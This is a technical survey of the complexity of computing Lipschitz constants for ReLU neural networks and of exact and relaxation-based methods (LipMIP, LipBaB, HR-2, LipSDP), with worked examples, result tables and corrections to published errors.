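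The output is the sum of the second-layer neurons, weighted by 1/(dᵢ + 1). An active neuron contributes at most dᵢ + 1 entries to the gradient, each of size 1/(dᵢ + 1), so its contribution has l1 norm at most 1. No two contributions cancel, because neurons that share an input contribute to the derivative in that input with the same sign. The largest l1 norm of the gradient, which is the Lipschitz constant for the l∞ norm on inputs, is therefore the size of the largest independent set.

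For a path with edges from a to b and from b to c, the largest independent set is {a, c}. When its two neurons are on, they contribute (1/2, −1/2, 0) and (0, −1/2, 1/2). The gradient is their sum, (1/2, −1, 1/2), whose l1 norm is 2.

For the l1 norm on inputs, the quantity to maximise is the largest entry of the gradient. Jordan and Dimakis add one more input that feeds every second-layer neuron, with weights chosen so that each active neuron adds 1/2 to the derivative with respect to this input. This derivative therefore measures the size of the independent set.

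The same construction shows that upper bounds are harder to prove than lower bounds. We can prove that L is at least k by naming one activation pattern whose gradient has norm at least k and using a linear program to confirm that the pattern occurs. To prove that L is at most k, we have to rule out every pattern whose gradient norm exceeds k. Deciding whether some gradient has norm at least k is NP-complete, and deciding whether L is at most k is coNP-complete, so short proofs of exact upper bounds exist for all networks only if NP = coNP.

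### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Jordan and Dimakis proved that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), no polynomial-time algorithm approximates these constants within a factor of order d^(1−c), for any c > 0. ETH is the conjecture that, for some fixed δ > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(δn) steps. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula built from clauses of three variables.

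The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, and OpenAI published its own in the same week of October 2026. OpenAI's algorithm has an exponent of order n·log log n/√(log n), as the blog Computational Complexity explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Theorems that assume ETH therefore need new proofs.

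Jordan and Dimakis's theorem is easy to repair. David Zuckerman proved that approximating the size of the largest independent set of an n-vertex graph within a factor of n^(1−c) is NP-hard for every c > 0. Building the network from the graph takes polynomial time, and the network's Lipschitz constant equals the size of that set. The theorem therefore holds if P ≠ NP. The refutation does not affect that assumption, because the new algorithms still take more than polynomial time.

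Jordan and Dimakis introduce d in the theorem as the number of inputs, but in their discussion they describe it as the encoding size of the network, which is the amount of data needed to write down its weights. Their network has n inputs and 3n ReLUs, so the proof supports a nearly linear factor in either of those numbers. The encoding size is larger, because the number of nonzero weights grows with the number of edges as well as vertices.

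The graphs that make the problem hard must have many edges. In a graph with n vertices and average degree Δ, a greedy algorithm finds an independent set of at least n/(Δ + 1) vertices. No independent set has more than n vertices, so the algorithm is within a factor Δ + 1 of the best. Graphs on which no efficient algorithm achieves a factor of n^(1−c) must therefore have average degree close to n, and so close to n² edges. As a result, the reduction gives a factor of only about √N in terms of the encoding size N.

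*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) repeats the stronger version with N, but also cites a result that makes the question moot. Froese and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with one hidden layer has a positive output for some input. Suppose such a network g has no biases, so that g(0) = 0, and we apply one more ReLU to its output. If g is never positive, ReLU(g) is zero everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is 0. Otherwise the constant is positive. An approximation within any factor must return 0 in the first case and a positive number in the second. So for networks with two hidden layers, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the Lipschitz constant within any guaranteed factor unless P = NP, whichever lp norm we use.

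The refutation of ETH does remove a lower bound on the running time of exact algorithms. If ETH were true, Computational Complexity notes, finding the largest clique in an n-vertex graph would take time exponential in n. The same would hold for independent sets, which are cliques in the complementary graph. By Jordan and Dimakis's construction, computing exact Lipschitz constants would then take time exponential in the number of neurons. NP-hardness alone does not imply this, since it is compatible with a running time such as 2^√n.

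None of this makes existing networks easier to analyse. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, so any formula large enough to benefit would be too large for a computer to store.

### Networks with few inputs

Hardness proofs that use one input per vertex or edge don't establish hardness for networks with only three or four inputs, such as some controllers. With one hidden layer of N neurons and d inputs, the neurons' zero sets are N hyperplanes, which cut the input space into at most about Nᵈ regions. For each fixed d, we can list all the regions in polynomial time, but the exponent grows with d. A better algorithm would take g(d)·N^C steps, where g can be any function and C does not depend on d.

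*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* gives evidence that no such algorithm exists. It proves that computing the constant is W[1]-hard in the input dimension, by a reduction from the problem of finding a clique with one vertex of each colour in a coloured graph. Such an algorithm for the Lipschitz constant would therefore give one for every problem in the class W[1], including finding a clique of size k, and most complexity theorists believe this is impossible. For networks with ℓ + 2 layers of weights, approximating the constant within any factor is hard for W[ℓ], a class that grows with ℓ.

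These results do not assume ETH, but ETH was one of the main reasons to believe that W[1]-hard problems have no such algorithms. That belief now has less support, though nobody has refuted it. The paper also stated that the exponent of N must grow in proportion to d. That bound did assume ETH, so the question is open again.

Depth can make even a single input hard. A one-input network with one hidden layer of n neurons has at most n + 1 pieces, which we can check directly. But consider the function

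g(x) = ReLU(2x) − 2·ReLU(2x − 1),

which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval [0, 1] and falls back to 0 on the second half. Applying g twice gives four pieces, and applying it k times gives 2ᵏ pieces from only 2k neurons. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) uses networks with exponentially many pieces to encode MAX-2SAT, the problem of satisfying as many two-variable clauses as possible. It proves that, for deep networks with one input and one output, even approximation within some constant factor above 1 is NP-hard.

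| Networks | What is out of reach | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | Exact l2 constant in polynomial time | P ≠ NP |
| Two hidden layers, l1 or l∞ | Factor d^(1−c), with d inputs, in polynomial time | ETH as published, but P ≠ NP is enough |
| Two hidden layers | Any factor in polynomial time | P ≠ NP |
| One hidden layer, d inputs | Exact constant in time g(d)·N^C | W[1]-hard problems have no such algorithm |
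| ℓ + 1 hidden layers, d inputs | Any factor in time g(d)·N^C | W[ℓ]-hard problems have no such algorithm |
| ℓ + 1 hidden layers, d inputs | Any factor with an exponent of N that grows more slowly than d | ETH, now refuted |
| Deep, one input | Some constant factor above 1 in polynomial time | P ≠ NP |

These results all concern the worst case. The exact Lipschitz constant may be far easier to compute for a trained network than for one that encodes a graph, and exact methods rely on this.

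### LipMIP: backpropagation as a mixed-integer program

Jordan and Dimakis's method, LipMIP, turns the search for the steepest gradient into a mixed-integer program. Such a program maximises a linear function subject to linear inequalities, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Solving one can take exponential time, but commercial solvers are often much faster in practice.

LipMIP builds the gradient norm from three operations:

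- an affine operation Wx + b;
- a conditional operation C(z), which is 1 for z > 0, 0 for z < 0, and either value at z = 0;
- a switch z·a, which multiplies a number z by a binary variable a.

A ReLU is a switch controlled by its own input, since ReLU(z) = z·C(z). Backpropagation starts with the output weights, multiplies each entry by the 0 or 1 of its neuron, applies the transposed weight matrix, and repeats this for each earlier layer. It therefore uses only switches and affine operations, and it reuses the binary variables from the forward pass. The norm at the end can also be written with these operations, because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) and max(y, z) = y + ReLU(z − y).

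To write the conditional and the switch as linear inequalities, we need numbers l and u such that l ≤ z ≤ u throughout the region. LipMIP obtains them by interval arithmetic. If a layer's inputs lie in a box with centre c and half-widths r, then the outputs of Wx + b lie in a box with centre Wc + b and half-widths |W|·r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The method passes boxes forwards through the network and then backwards through the gradient calculation. A neuron whose interval lies entirely above or below zero has a fixed state and needs no binary variable. For the others, with l ≤ 0 ≤ u, the conditional becomes

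l·(1 − a) ≤ z ≤ u·a.

If a = 1, this says that z lies between 0 and u, and if a = 0, that z lies between l and 0. The inequalities in Jordan and Dimakis's appendix contain a slip and would exclude every z between −1 and 0, but these two match the operation as they define it. The switch y = z·a becomes

l·a ≤ y ≤ u·a and z − u·(1 − a) ≤ y ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

For a = 0 the first pair gives y = 0, and for a = 1 the second pair gives y = z.

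For the running network on the square where x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, the program has three binary variables, with

−2·(1 − a1) ≤ x1 + x2 ≤ 2·a1,
−2·(1 − a2) ≤ x1 − x2 ≤ 2·a2,
−(1 − a3) ≤ x1 ≤ a3.

The gradient is (a1 + a2 − a3, a1 − a2). With the l1 norm on inputs, the program maximises the larger of the two entries' absolute values. At x1 = x2 = 0, all three conditions hold for every choice of the binary variables, including a1 = a2 = 1 and a3 = 0. This choice gives the gradient (2, 0), so the program returns 2, although the true constant is 1. Jordan and Dimakis guarantee an exact answer only for networks in general position. For other networks, such as this one, LipMIP's answer is an upper bound.

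A solver begins by letting each binary variable take any value between 0 and 1. This gives a linear program whose optimum is at least as large as the true one. The solver then fixes a variable to 0 in one branch and to 1 in the other, solves both, and continues with the remaining branch that has the largest bound. That bound is always an upper bound on the constant, so the solver can stop early and still return a valid result.

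Jordan and Dimakis measured how much time early stopping saves. On random networks with two hidden layers of 16 neurons, the solver took 363 seconds on average to find the exact answer, 356 seconds to guarantee an answer within 10%, and 133 seconds to guarantee one within 100%. On networks trained on synthetic data, the times were 60, 51 and 15 seconds. Most of the time therefore went into reaching the 10% guarantee. The linear program alone took a few hundredths of a second but overestimated the constants more than fourfold.

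### LipBaB: splitting the input region

*LipBaB* (Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, 2021) also branches on the states of neurons, but it divides the input region and calculates the bounds without a general-purpose integer solver. It marks each neuron as on, off or undecided over the region, then multiplies out the Jacobian with the interval [0, 1] in place of each undecided slope, which gives an interval for every entry. Replacing each interval by its largest absolute value gives a matrix whose norm is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. This works for every lp norm, whereas LipMIP needs norms that linear inequalities can describe.

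At each step, the algorithm takes the part of the region with the highest bound and picks an undecided neuron in the earliest layer that has one. Within that part, the neuron's input is an affine function z of the network's inputs, so the conditions z > 0 and z < 0 split the part along a flat boundary. A linear program checks that each half contains a point. The split may also determine whether other neurons are active, and the algorithm recomputes the bound for each half. When no undecided neurons remain in a part, the network is affine there and the norm of its Jacobian is its exact Lipschitz constant on that part. The search ends when the part with the highest bound has no undecided neurons.

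On the running network, again for the l1 norm on the same square, the search goes as follows:

1. With all three neurons undecided, the gradient's first entry lies in [0, 1] + [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 2] and its second in [−1, 1], so the bound is 2.
2. Split on neuron 3. For x1 > 0, the first entry lies in [−1, 1] and the bound falls to 1. For x1 < 0, it lies in [0, 2] and the bound stays at 2.
3. Split the half with x1 < 0 on neuron 1. If x1 + x2 > 0, then x2 is positive and neuron 2 must be off, so the gradient is exactly (1, 1), with norm 1. If x1 + x2 < 0, only neuron 2 is undecided and the bound is 1.

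No remaining bound exceeds 1, and one affine piece attains 1, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. The spurious pattern never appears as a final piece, because LipBaB's conditions are strict and no input satisfies them for that pattern.

The search examined five parts of the square, including the square itself. If the region contains p activation regions, the algorithm examines at most 2p − 1 parts, which is 11 here. It examines fewer when bounds discard large parts of the region early. To obtain the global constant, we start with every neuron undecided and no limits on the inputs.

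Bhowmick and colleagues warn that linear programming software cannot enforce a strict inequality exactly. Their solver allowed violations of up to 10⁻⁷, so in rare cases it could accept an activation pattern that no input produces and report too large a Lipschitz constant. The tolerance also limits what shifting a bias can fix. Replacing ReLU(x1) with ReLU(x1 + 10⁻⁹) puts the example network in general position, but a solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁷ would still accept the impossible pattern at the origin.

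### A quadratic formulation with bounds on both sides

Sbihi, Jan and Couellan (2024), in *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem*, study the difference between z ≥ 0 and z > 0 by defining two optimisation problems over activation patterns. The first allows a neuron with input zero to be on or off, and its optimum is an upper bound on L. The second includes only patterns that occur when every neuron has a nonzero input, and its optimum is a lower bound. The two optima are equal in general position. They differ when x − 1 is written as ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x), an example from the paper in which the upper problem gives 2 and the lower problem gives the correct value, 1.

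The lower problem is exact whenever the neurons' zero sets have total volume zero. This holds for the running network, whose zero sets are lines. It can fail when a neuron receives exactly zero throughout a region. For example, let

f(x) = 5·ReLU(ReLU(−x) + 1) + ReLU(−ReLU(x)).

The second term is always zero, so f has slope −5 for negative x and 0 for positive x, and its Lipschitz constant is 5. But for every negative x, the input to the second term's outer ReLU is exactly 0, so that ReLU is neither strictly on nor strictly off. The lower problem therefore excludes the negative half-line and returns 0. The upper problem returns 6, because at x = 0 the second term can contribute a false slope of −1. LipBaB's splitting rule, taken literally, would also discard the negative half-line.

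To avoid strict inequalities, Sbihi and colleagues require each neuron's input to stay at least some small distance from zero. The result is still a lower bound, and it reaches the optimum of the strict problem once the distance is small enough. For a network without biases on the whole input space, any positive distance is small enough, because scaling up the network's input also scales up every neuron's input. On the running network, this version would return 1 for the l1 norm and √2 for the l2 norm.

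The "MIQCQP" of the title stands for mixed-integer quadratically constrained quadratic program. Sbihi and colleagues send a direction y of length at most 1 forwards through the network, whereas LipMIP runs the gradient calculation backwards. They multiply y by the same weights and binary variables as the input, and maximise its length at the output. They leave the products of binary and continuous variables as quadratic terms, so the formulation needs no precomputed bounds. It covers the l2 norm as well as l1 and l∞, and the region can be a Euclidean ball. They report no numerical experiments, so it is unknown whether these advantages outweigh the greater difficulty of quadratic programs.

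### Sizes, times and errors

Bhowmick and colleagues report times for four small networks. The table shows their results for the l2 norm.

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Inputs | Time for exact constant | First upper bound divided by exact constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 4 | 0.09 s | 1.3 |
| 15, 10 | 10 | 0.28 s | 1.4 |
| 20, 15, 10 | 10 | 3.35 s | 2.5 |
| 30, 30, 30 | 10 | 79 s | 7.2 |

Doubling the number of neurons from 45 to 90 made the exact calculation more than 20 times slower, even though the ten inputs of the larger networks ranged only from 0 to 0.1. For the largest network, computing a bound within a factor of two took 19 seconds.

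The largest network in Jordan and Dimakis's experiments had 120 hidden neurons in three layers, with 8 inputs and 100 classes. Calculating the constants for the rival classes one at a time took about 98 seconds per input on average. The number of neurons is only a rough guide to difficulty, since a neuron adds no difficulty if its state is fixed over the region. A classifier with 784 inputs and 60 hidden neurons took 69 seconds on average over l∞ balls of radius 0.1, with a standard deviation as large as the mean. Jordan and Dimakis did not expect the method to scale to large image classifiers.

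They argued that exact answers are still useful for measuring the error of faster methods. The next table gives their results for the l∞ norm on two kinds of network. The first distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. The second has ten inputs and is trained on synthetic data, and its Lipschitz constant is computed over the whole unit cube. Random sampling takes the largest gradient norm at 1,000 points, and CLEVER extrapolates from a larger sample. LipLP solves the linear relaxation of LipMIP, and FastLip uses interval arithmetic on the gradient. LipSDP uses semidefinite programming, and SeqLip estimates the effect of each layer's ReLUs separately.

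| Method | Type of answer | Digits: time | Digits: error | Synthetic: time | Synthetic: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | lower bound | 0.33 s | −42% | 0.30 s | −33% |
| CLEVER | estimate | 20.6 s | −37% | 1.8 s | +28% |
| LipMIP | exact | 69.2 s | 0 | 38.8 s | 0 |
| LipLP | upper bound | 0.23 s | +39% | 0.03 s | +362% |
| FastLip | upper bound | 0.002 s | +63% | 0.001 s | +388% |
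| LipSDP | upper bound | 20.6 s | +114% | 2.7 s | +39% |
| SeqLip | estimate | 0.02 s | +120% | 0.02 s | +99% |
| Layer product | upper bound | under 0.001 s | +213% | under 0.001 s | +997% |

The ranking of the upper bounds depends on the task. LipLP and FastLip give tighter bounds than LipSDP on the digits but much looser ones on the synthetic data. Their interval bounds are tight on small balls and loose on the whole cube, whereas LipSDP calculates a global constant, which does not shrink when the region is small. LipSDP also works in the l2 norm, so Jordan and Dimakis multiply its result by the square root of the number of inputs to get a valid l∞ bound, a factor of 28 for the digits and about 3.2 for the synthetic data. CLEVER underestimates one set of constants and overestimates the other, so its output is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

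Their results for the l1 norm on the digits need a correction. They report an error of about 16,000% for LipSDP, again after multiplying by 28. The multiplication is unnecessary for this norm, because the largest entry of a gradient never exceeds its l2 length. Without the multiplication, the error would be about 480%.

Jordan and Dimakis also used LipMIP to track the Lipschitz constant of a small network with two inputs during training. The constant rose, and so did the absolute errors of the faster estimates. Penalising large weights with a squared l2 term gave a higher constant than no penalty, although many practitioners would expect it to make a network less steep. Training on adversarial examples gave the lowest constant. An estimator that is wrong by a factor of two could not have established this ranking, even for the one dataset and architecture tested.

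Sometimes an upper bound is exact, so no search over patterns is needed. Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, calculate a semidefinite upper bound on the local constant and give a test that can confirm the bound is exact. The calculation is too slow for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so they first build a smaller network that behaves identically near the chosen input.

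## Upper bounds by relaxation and bound propagation

Exact solvers slow down badly at around a hundred neurons, so larger networks need methods that compute only an upper bound. These methods replace the search over activation patterns with an easier problem whose optimum is never below the true Lipschitz constant. They differ mainly in how much of the Clarke derivative of ReLU they keep.

Let z be a neuron's input and u the slope of its ReLU. The allowed pairs (z, u) form a step that rises from u = 0 to u = 1 at z = 0. Polynomial optimisation keeps this step except for the fractional slopes at z = 0, which never increase the maximum. Other methods keep only the range of u and ignore its dependence on z. Bound propagation first bounds z over a region, then treats u as unknown only for neurons whose input might change sign there. The largest chain-rule derivative is already a valid upper bound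 on the Lipschitz constant, so a relaxation that allows more slopes also gives a valid bound.

### The step as polynomials

Chen and colleagues describe the step with one equation and one inequality:

u·(u − 1) = 0 and (u − 1/2)·z ≥ 0.

The equation forces u to be 0 or 1, and the inequality selects the right value. For z = 3, the inequality requires u ≥ 1/2, so u = 1. For z = −3, it requires u ≤ 1/2, so u = 0. At z = 0, it allows both values.

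The norm of the gradient also has to become a polynomial. With the l∞ norm on inputs, we measure a gradient (g1, g2) by |g1| + |g2|, which is the largest value of t1·g1 + t2·g2 with t1² ≤ 1 and t2² ≤ 1. For the running network, the problem is to maximise

t1·(u1 + u2 − u3) + t2·(u1 − u2)

subject to these limits on t1 and t2, the equation uⱼ·(uⱼ − 1) = 0 for each neuron, and

(u1 − 1/2)·(x1 + x2) ≥ 0, (u2 − 1/2)·(x1 − x2) ≥ 0 and (u3 − 1/2)·x1 ≥ 0.

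The optimum is 2, the true l∞ constant. Deeper networks also need the polynomial description of ReLU itself to pass values from one layer to the next. Rewriting the problem this way allows us to relax it systematically, though it doesn't make the problem easier, since polynomial optimisation is NP-hard in general.

### The moment hierarchy

Jean-Bernard Lasserre, one of Chen's co-authors, introduced this method in 2001. In their smallest example, Chen and co-authors minimise x1·x2 over the disc x1² + x2² ≤ 1. The minimum is −1/2, at (1/√2, −1/√2).

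Imagine drawing the point (x1, x2) at random from the disc, and write y20, y11 and y02 for the averages of x1², x1·x2 and x2². The average of x1·x2 cannot be below the minimum, and a draw that always returns the best point attains it. We can therefore minimise y11 over all random draws instead. The objective is now linear, but we have to know which numbers are the averages of some draw. The hierarchy uses conditions that every draw satisfies. The average of a square is never negative, so (x1 + x2)² gives

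y20 + 2·y11 + y02 ≥ 0.

Every point lies in the disc, so y20 + y02 ≤ 1. Together these give y11 ≥ −1/2, which is exact.

The first level of the hierarchy applies the same condition to the square of every polynomial a + b·x1 + c·x2. This is equivalent to requiring the matrix with rows (1, y10, y01), (y10, y20, y11) and (y01, y11, y02) to be positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues. Optimising a linear function under such a condition is called semidefinite programming, and standard solvers do it efficiently for matrices of moderate size. When the objective and constraints are quadratic, the first level is a relaxation Naum Shor studied in 1987.

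The second level uses squares of quadratic polynomials, so it involves averages of products of up to four variables. Each level gives a bound at least as tight as the one before. On a bounded region, under a mild technical condition, the bounds converge to the true optimum.

Shor's relaxation is not exact for the running network. To see why, substitute uⱼ = (1 + sⱼ)/2, so that each sⱼ is −1 or 1. The objective becomes half of

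t1·(1 − s3) + t1·s1 + t1·s2 + t2·s1 − t2·s2.

The first term is at most 2. The other four also add up to at most 2, because s1 + s2 and s1 − s2 cannot both be nonzero. But the first-level conditions allow t1·s1, t1·s2 and t2·s1 to each have average 1/√2 while t2·s2 has average −1/√2, which brings the total of these four terms to 2√2. On any region containing the origin, the inequalities for z impose no constraint, so Shor's bound is 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41 instead of 2.

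The second level closes this gap. Its conditions imply that the average of t1·(s1 + s2) is at most 1 plus the average of s1·s2, and that the average of t2·(s1 − s2) is at most 1 minus the average of s1·s2. Adding the two inequalities gives an upper bound of 2.

For networks with one hidden layer and the l∞ norm on inputs, Grothendieck's inequality implies that Shor's first-level bound is less than 1.79 times the largest gradient norm over all conceivable activation patterns. That maximum may be well above the true Lipschitz constant if no input produces the patterns with the largest gradients.

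### HR-2

Higher levels are hard to use because their matrices are so large. Magron and Wang (2022) explain in *Sparse Polynomial Optimization* that the matrices at level r for n variables have a size proportional to the binomial coefficient C(n + r, r). A network with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 500 neurons has 2,068 variables, counting x, t and u, so the matrix has 2,069 rows at the first level and more than two million at the second.

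Sparse versions of the hierarchy replace this matrix with smaller ones when each constraint involves only a few variables. But in a fully connected network, each neuron's constraint involves every input, so even the smaller matrices would have about 309,000 rows.

HR-2, the method of Chen and colleagues, treats z as a separate variable. The two conditions that describe the step then involve only uⱼ and zⱼ, and the second-level matrix for a pair of variables has only six rows. Each input xᵢ forms a similar pair with tᵢ. The only conditions that involve many variables are the affine equations z = Ax + b. For each of these equations, HR-2 requires the difference between the two sides, and the square of that difference, to have average zero. One large first-level matrix connects all the pairs.

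HR-2 is short for "heuristic relaxation", but only the choice of which conditions to keep is heuristic. HR-2 always gives an upper bound, and this bound is never worse than Shor's. It is no better than Shor's for the running network on a region around the origin, because the gap there comes from products of t and u, which HR-2 treats only at the first level.

With two hidden layers, the objective contains products of three variables (cubic terms), which a first-level matrix does not cover. Chen and colleagues add a three-row matrix for each cubic term. An alternative, introducing a new variable for every product of two slopes, would add 10,000 variables for two layers of 100 neurons.

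### Slopes that ignore the input

LipOpt, an earlier method by Fabian Latorre, Paul Rolland and Volkan Cevher, keeps only the condition 0 ≤ u ≤ 1. This condition applies to any activation function whose slope stays between 0 and 1, including some that have no polynomial description. *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (2020) describes LipOpt as a method for sparse networks with smooth activation functions.

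The bound becomes looser when the relaxation loses the connection between u and z, not when it allows fractional slopes. On the square of half-width 1 around (4, 1), all three neurons of the running network receive positive inputs, so Chen and colleagues' constraints force every slope to be 1. The gradient is then (1, 0) and the l∞ constant is 1. With only the constraint 0 ≤ u ≤ 1, the input no longer affects the problem and the optimum is 2, the same as for the whole plane.

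LipOpt relaxes its problem to a linear program, using the fact that products of nonnegative quantities such as uⱼ and 1 − uₖ are nonnegative. A higher degree allows longer products and gives tighter bounds, but requires much more computation. Chen and colleagues compared the methods on random networks with 80 inputs and 80 hidden neurons. On one of the sparser networks, LipOpt gave a bound of 1.55 at degree 3 and 1.43 at degree 4, while HR-2 gave 1.45. On the least sparse network, LipOpt gave 4.68 at degree 3 and ran out of memory at degree 4, while HR-2 gave 2.68 in about a seventh of the time degree 3 took. The largest gradient norm among 50,000 random points for that network was 1.86.

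SeqLip also lets every slope range from 0 to 1, but considers only two neighbouring layers at a time. Its analysis helps explain why the layer product gets so loose with depth. Let a be the direction in which one layer's output is largest and b the direction to which the next layer responds most. The slopes uⱼ between them scale the coordinates, so the largest fraction of the worst case that the two layers can reach is the maximum of |Σ uⱼ·aⱼ·bⱼ|. Luo and colleagues give Virmaux and Scaman's result that, if a and b are independent random directions, this maximum tends to 1/π as the dimension grows. By this estimate, the layer product is too large by a factor of about π for each hidden layer, or roughly 94,000 for ten. The weights of trained networks are not independent, so this is only a guide.

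### Certified digits

The largest network that Chen and colleagues analysed classifies MNIST handwritten digits and has 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 500 neurons. It comes from earlier work on certified defences by Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang. The table gives bounds for one of the network's ten scores, with the l∞ norm on inputs.

| Region | Sampled lower bound | HR-2 | Shor | HR-2 time | Shor time |
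|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius 10 ("global") | 9.69 | 14.56 | 17.85 | 12,246 | 2,869 |
| Radius 0.1 ("local") | 8.20 | 12.70 | 16.07 | 20,596 | 4,217 |

Chen and colleagues do not give units for their running times. If the times are in seconds, the global HR-2 bound took about 3.4 hours to compute on a laptop and Shor's took 48 minutes. LipOpt ran out of memory. The "global" bounds hold only on a ball of radius 10 around the origin, which contains every image because pixel values lie between 0 and 1. The HR-2 bound of 14.56 is at most about 50% too high, since the true constant on that ball is at least 9.69.

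To certify predictions, Chen and colleagues bounded the difference between each pair of scores on a ball of radius 2 around the origin. This ball contains every image and every small change to it, so they could use the same constants for all 10,000 test images. The method certified 98.8% of the images against changes of up to 0.01 per pixel, 90.2% at 0.05 and 67.6% at 0.1. Raghunathan and colleagues' own certificate had covered 65% at 0.1.

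Modest differences between bounds can greatly change the share of points certified. For a small classifier of random points in 80 dimensions, HR-2 certified 62% of points at radius 0.03 and 37% at radius 0.05, while LipOpt certified 5% and 0%.

### LipSDP

In *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) presented LipSDP, which compares two inputs directly instead of differentiating the network. It therefore needs no chain rule and no convention for slopes at kinks.

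Suppose two inputs to the network differ by v. Let d be the resulting difference in what one neuron receives, and h the difference in what it outputs. By Lebourg's mean value theorem, the slope h/d belongs to the Clarke derivative of ReLU at some point in between. Every such slope lies in [0, 1], which is the Clarke derivative at zero. So h = s·d for some s between 0 and 1, and

h·(d − h) = s·(1 − s)·d² ≥ 0.

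LipSDP uses only one fact about ReLU, that each product hⱼ·(dⱼ − hⱼ) is nonnegative. To prove that a network's l2 constant is at most √ρ, it tries to write ρ·‖v‖² minus the squared change in output as a sum of squares and positive multiples of these products.

For the running network, the output changes by h1 + h2 − h3, and the neurons' inputs change by d1 = v1 + v2, d2 = v1 − v2 and d3 = v1. With ρ = 4 we have the identity

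4·(v1² + v2²) − (h1 + h2 − h3)²
= 4·[h1·(d1 − h1) + h2·(d2 − h2) + h3·(d3 − h3)]
+ (2·v1 − h1 − h2 − h3)² + (2·v2 − h1 + h2)² + (h1 − h2)² + 2·h3².

Multiplying out both sides confirms it. Everything on the right is nonnegative, so the output changes by at most 2·‖v‖. The certified constant is 2, while the layer product is 3 and the true value is √2.

A semidefinite program finds such identities automatically. For a network with first-layer weights W and a row c of output weights, LipSDP looks for the smallest ρ such that the block matrix

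[ −ρ·I, WᵀT ]
[ TW, −2T + cᵀc ]

has no positive eigenvalues. Here T is a diagonal matrix with one nonnegative multiplier for each neuron. In the identity above, T = 2I.

Unlike the layer product, this bound doesn't change when we divide a neuron's incoming weights by 10 and multiply its outgoing weight by 10. This rescaling shrinks the neuron's products hⱼ·(dⱼ − hⱼ) by a factor of 100, and a multiplier 100 times larger compensates exactly.

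### What a bound without biases can prove

No other choice of T gives a bound below 2 for the running network. The identity contains only differences, in which the biases cancel, so any bound derived from it must also hold for every other network with the same weights. These include the shifted network with ReLU(x1 − ε), whose constant is 2.

Even the identity function shows this limit. Written as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), it has Lipschitz constant 1. Adding biases gives a different function, ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(−x + 1), which has slope 2 between −1 and 1. LipSDP's bound does not depend on the biases, so it must hold for both networks and cannot be less than 2 for the identity.

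In the original experiments, Fazlyab and colleagues compared the LipSDP bounds with the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they called a naive lower bound. They found the two close for networks trained on MNIST and concluded that LipSDP was close to the true constant. But the norm of the product is the slope when every neuron is on, which may never happen, so it can exceed the true constant. For the identity above, it is 2, twice the true constant. Large enough biases can always switch every neuron on, so no method that ignores biases can give a valid bound below this norm. The experiments therefore show that LipSDP was close to the best such a method can do, but not how close it was to the true constant.

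The LipSDP bound for the running network becomes 2√2 ≈ 2.83 when converted to the l∞ norm. In *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022) derived semidefinite programs directly for l∞ changes and found that they ran faster and gave tighter bounds than existing tools.

The condition h·(d − h) ≥ 0 also holds for tanh, so LipSDP produces the same bound if tanh replaces ReLU. LipSDP in its original form does not apply to activation functions that mix several neurons. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) gives new inequalities for three such functions, including GroupSort, which sorts the values within each group of neurons.

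### The error in the most accurate variant

Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three versions of LipSDP. LipSDP-Layer uses one multiplier per layer, LipSDP-Neuron uses one per neuron, and LipSDP-Network adds a multiplier for every pair of neurons. They presented LipSDP-Network as the most accurate, but Pauli, Koch and colleagues showed in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) that this version is wrong.

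The extra multipliers rely on the claim that, for any two neurons,

(h1 − h2)·[(d1 − d2) − (h1 − h2)] ≥ 0.

The claim fails because d1 and d2 are changes in the inputs of two neurons, h1 and h2 are the corresponding changes in output, and the neurons may start from different points on the ReLU graph. It would hold if d1 and d2 were themselves inputs to ReLU and h1 and h2 the corresponding outputs. In Pauli and colleagues' counterexample, one neuron's input rises from −1.5 to 0 and the other's from 0 to 1. Then d1 = 1.5 and d2 = 1, but h1 = 0 and h2 = 1, so the left-hand side is −1 · (0.5 + 1) = −1.5.

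They also give a network for which the mistake is as bad as it can be:

f(x) = −tanh(−x − 1) + tanh(−x + 1) − 0.5.

This function resembles a cosine near the origin, and its slope reaches about 0.93. Both neurons have the same incoming weight, so d1 = d2 and the false inequality reduces to −(h1 − h2)² ≥ 0. This would force h1 = h2, so the output would never change, and the method certifies constants as close to zero as we like.

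The correction allows only diagonal matrices T, which leaves LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer unchanged. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated the error after it had been corrected. Its splitting of LipSDP's large matrix condition into equivalent smaller ones is sound, but it also lets T have entries near the diagonal. Its bounds are guaranteed to hold only when these off-diagonal entries are zero.

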